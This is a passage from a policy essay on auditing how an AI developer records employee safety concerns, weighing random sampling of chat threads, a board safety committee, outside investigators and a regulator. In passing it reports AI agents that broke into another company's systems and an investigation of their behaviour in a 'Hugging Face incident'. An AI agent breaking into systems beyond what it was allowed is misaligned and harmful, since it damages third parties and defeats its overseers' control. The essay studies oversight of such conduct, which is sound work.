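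An auditor who sees only the records cannot discover which ones are missing, so somebody has to start from the chat messages. Suppose an auditor randomly picks 50 threads in which an employee raised a serious concern and the work went on. If one in ten such cases had no record, the chance of finding at least one gap would be over 99 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). If only one in fifty had no record, it would be about 64 per cent. Six people could do this, which partly answers Krell. But a sample measures how well the company keeps records in general, and would probably miss a single unrecorded warning among thousands.

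The auditor also needs a say in which months and teams to examine. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the observation in late May. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now includes a method for analysing a developer's internal incidents. According to Tom's Guide, investigators using METR's approach would read transcripts and interview employees. They could also ask who first knew of the problem and whom that person told.

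A board committee is better placed than an auditor to act on what the records contain. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the committee should not depend on executives to choose which concerns it sees. The company could automatically send it every serious concern past its review date and any that an employee still disputed. If there were hundreds, the directors could tell from the number alone that something was wrong.

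Both of these checks depend on the company's consent. Tom's Guide notes that embedded evaluation is voluntary, and a developer could end it after an embarrassing report. California's attorney general can demand documents in court, but he sued only after the agents had broken into another company. A regulator with inspectors, like the NRC at a nuclear plant, could read the records before anything went wrong. But regulators filter concerns too, as Davis-Besse showed, and reviewers would probably write more cautiously for an inspector who could fine their employer.

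The board committee could therefore deal with overdue and disputed concerns, while an outside auditor sampled the chat messages and published how often a record was missing. The law would require developers to keep the records for a fixed number of years and let a regulator read them, so that a company could not stop recording decisions when the records became inconvenient.
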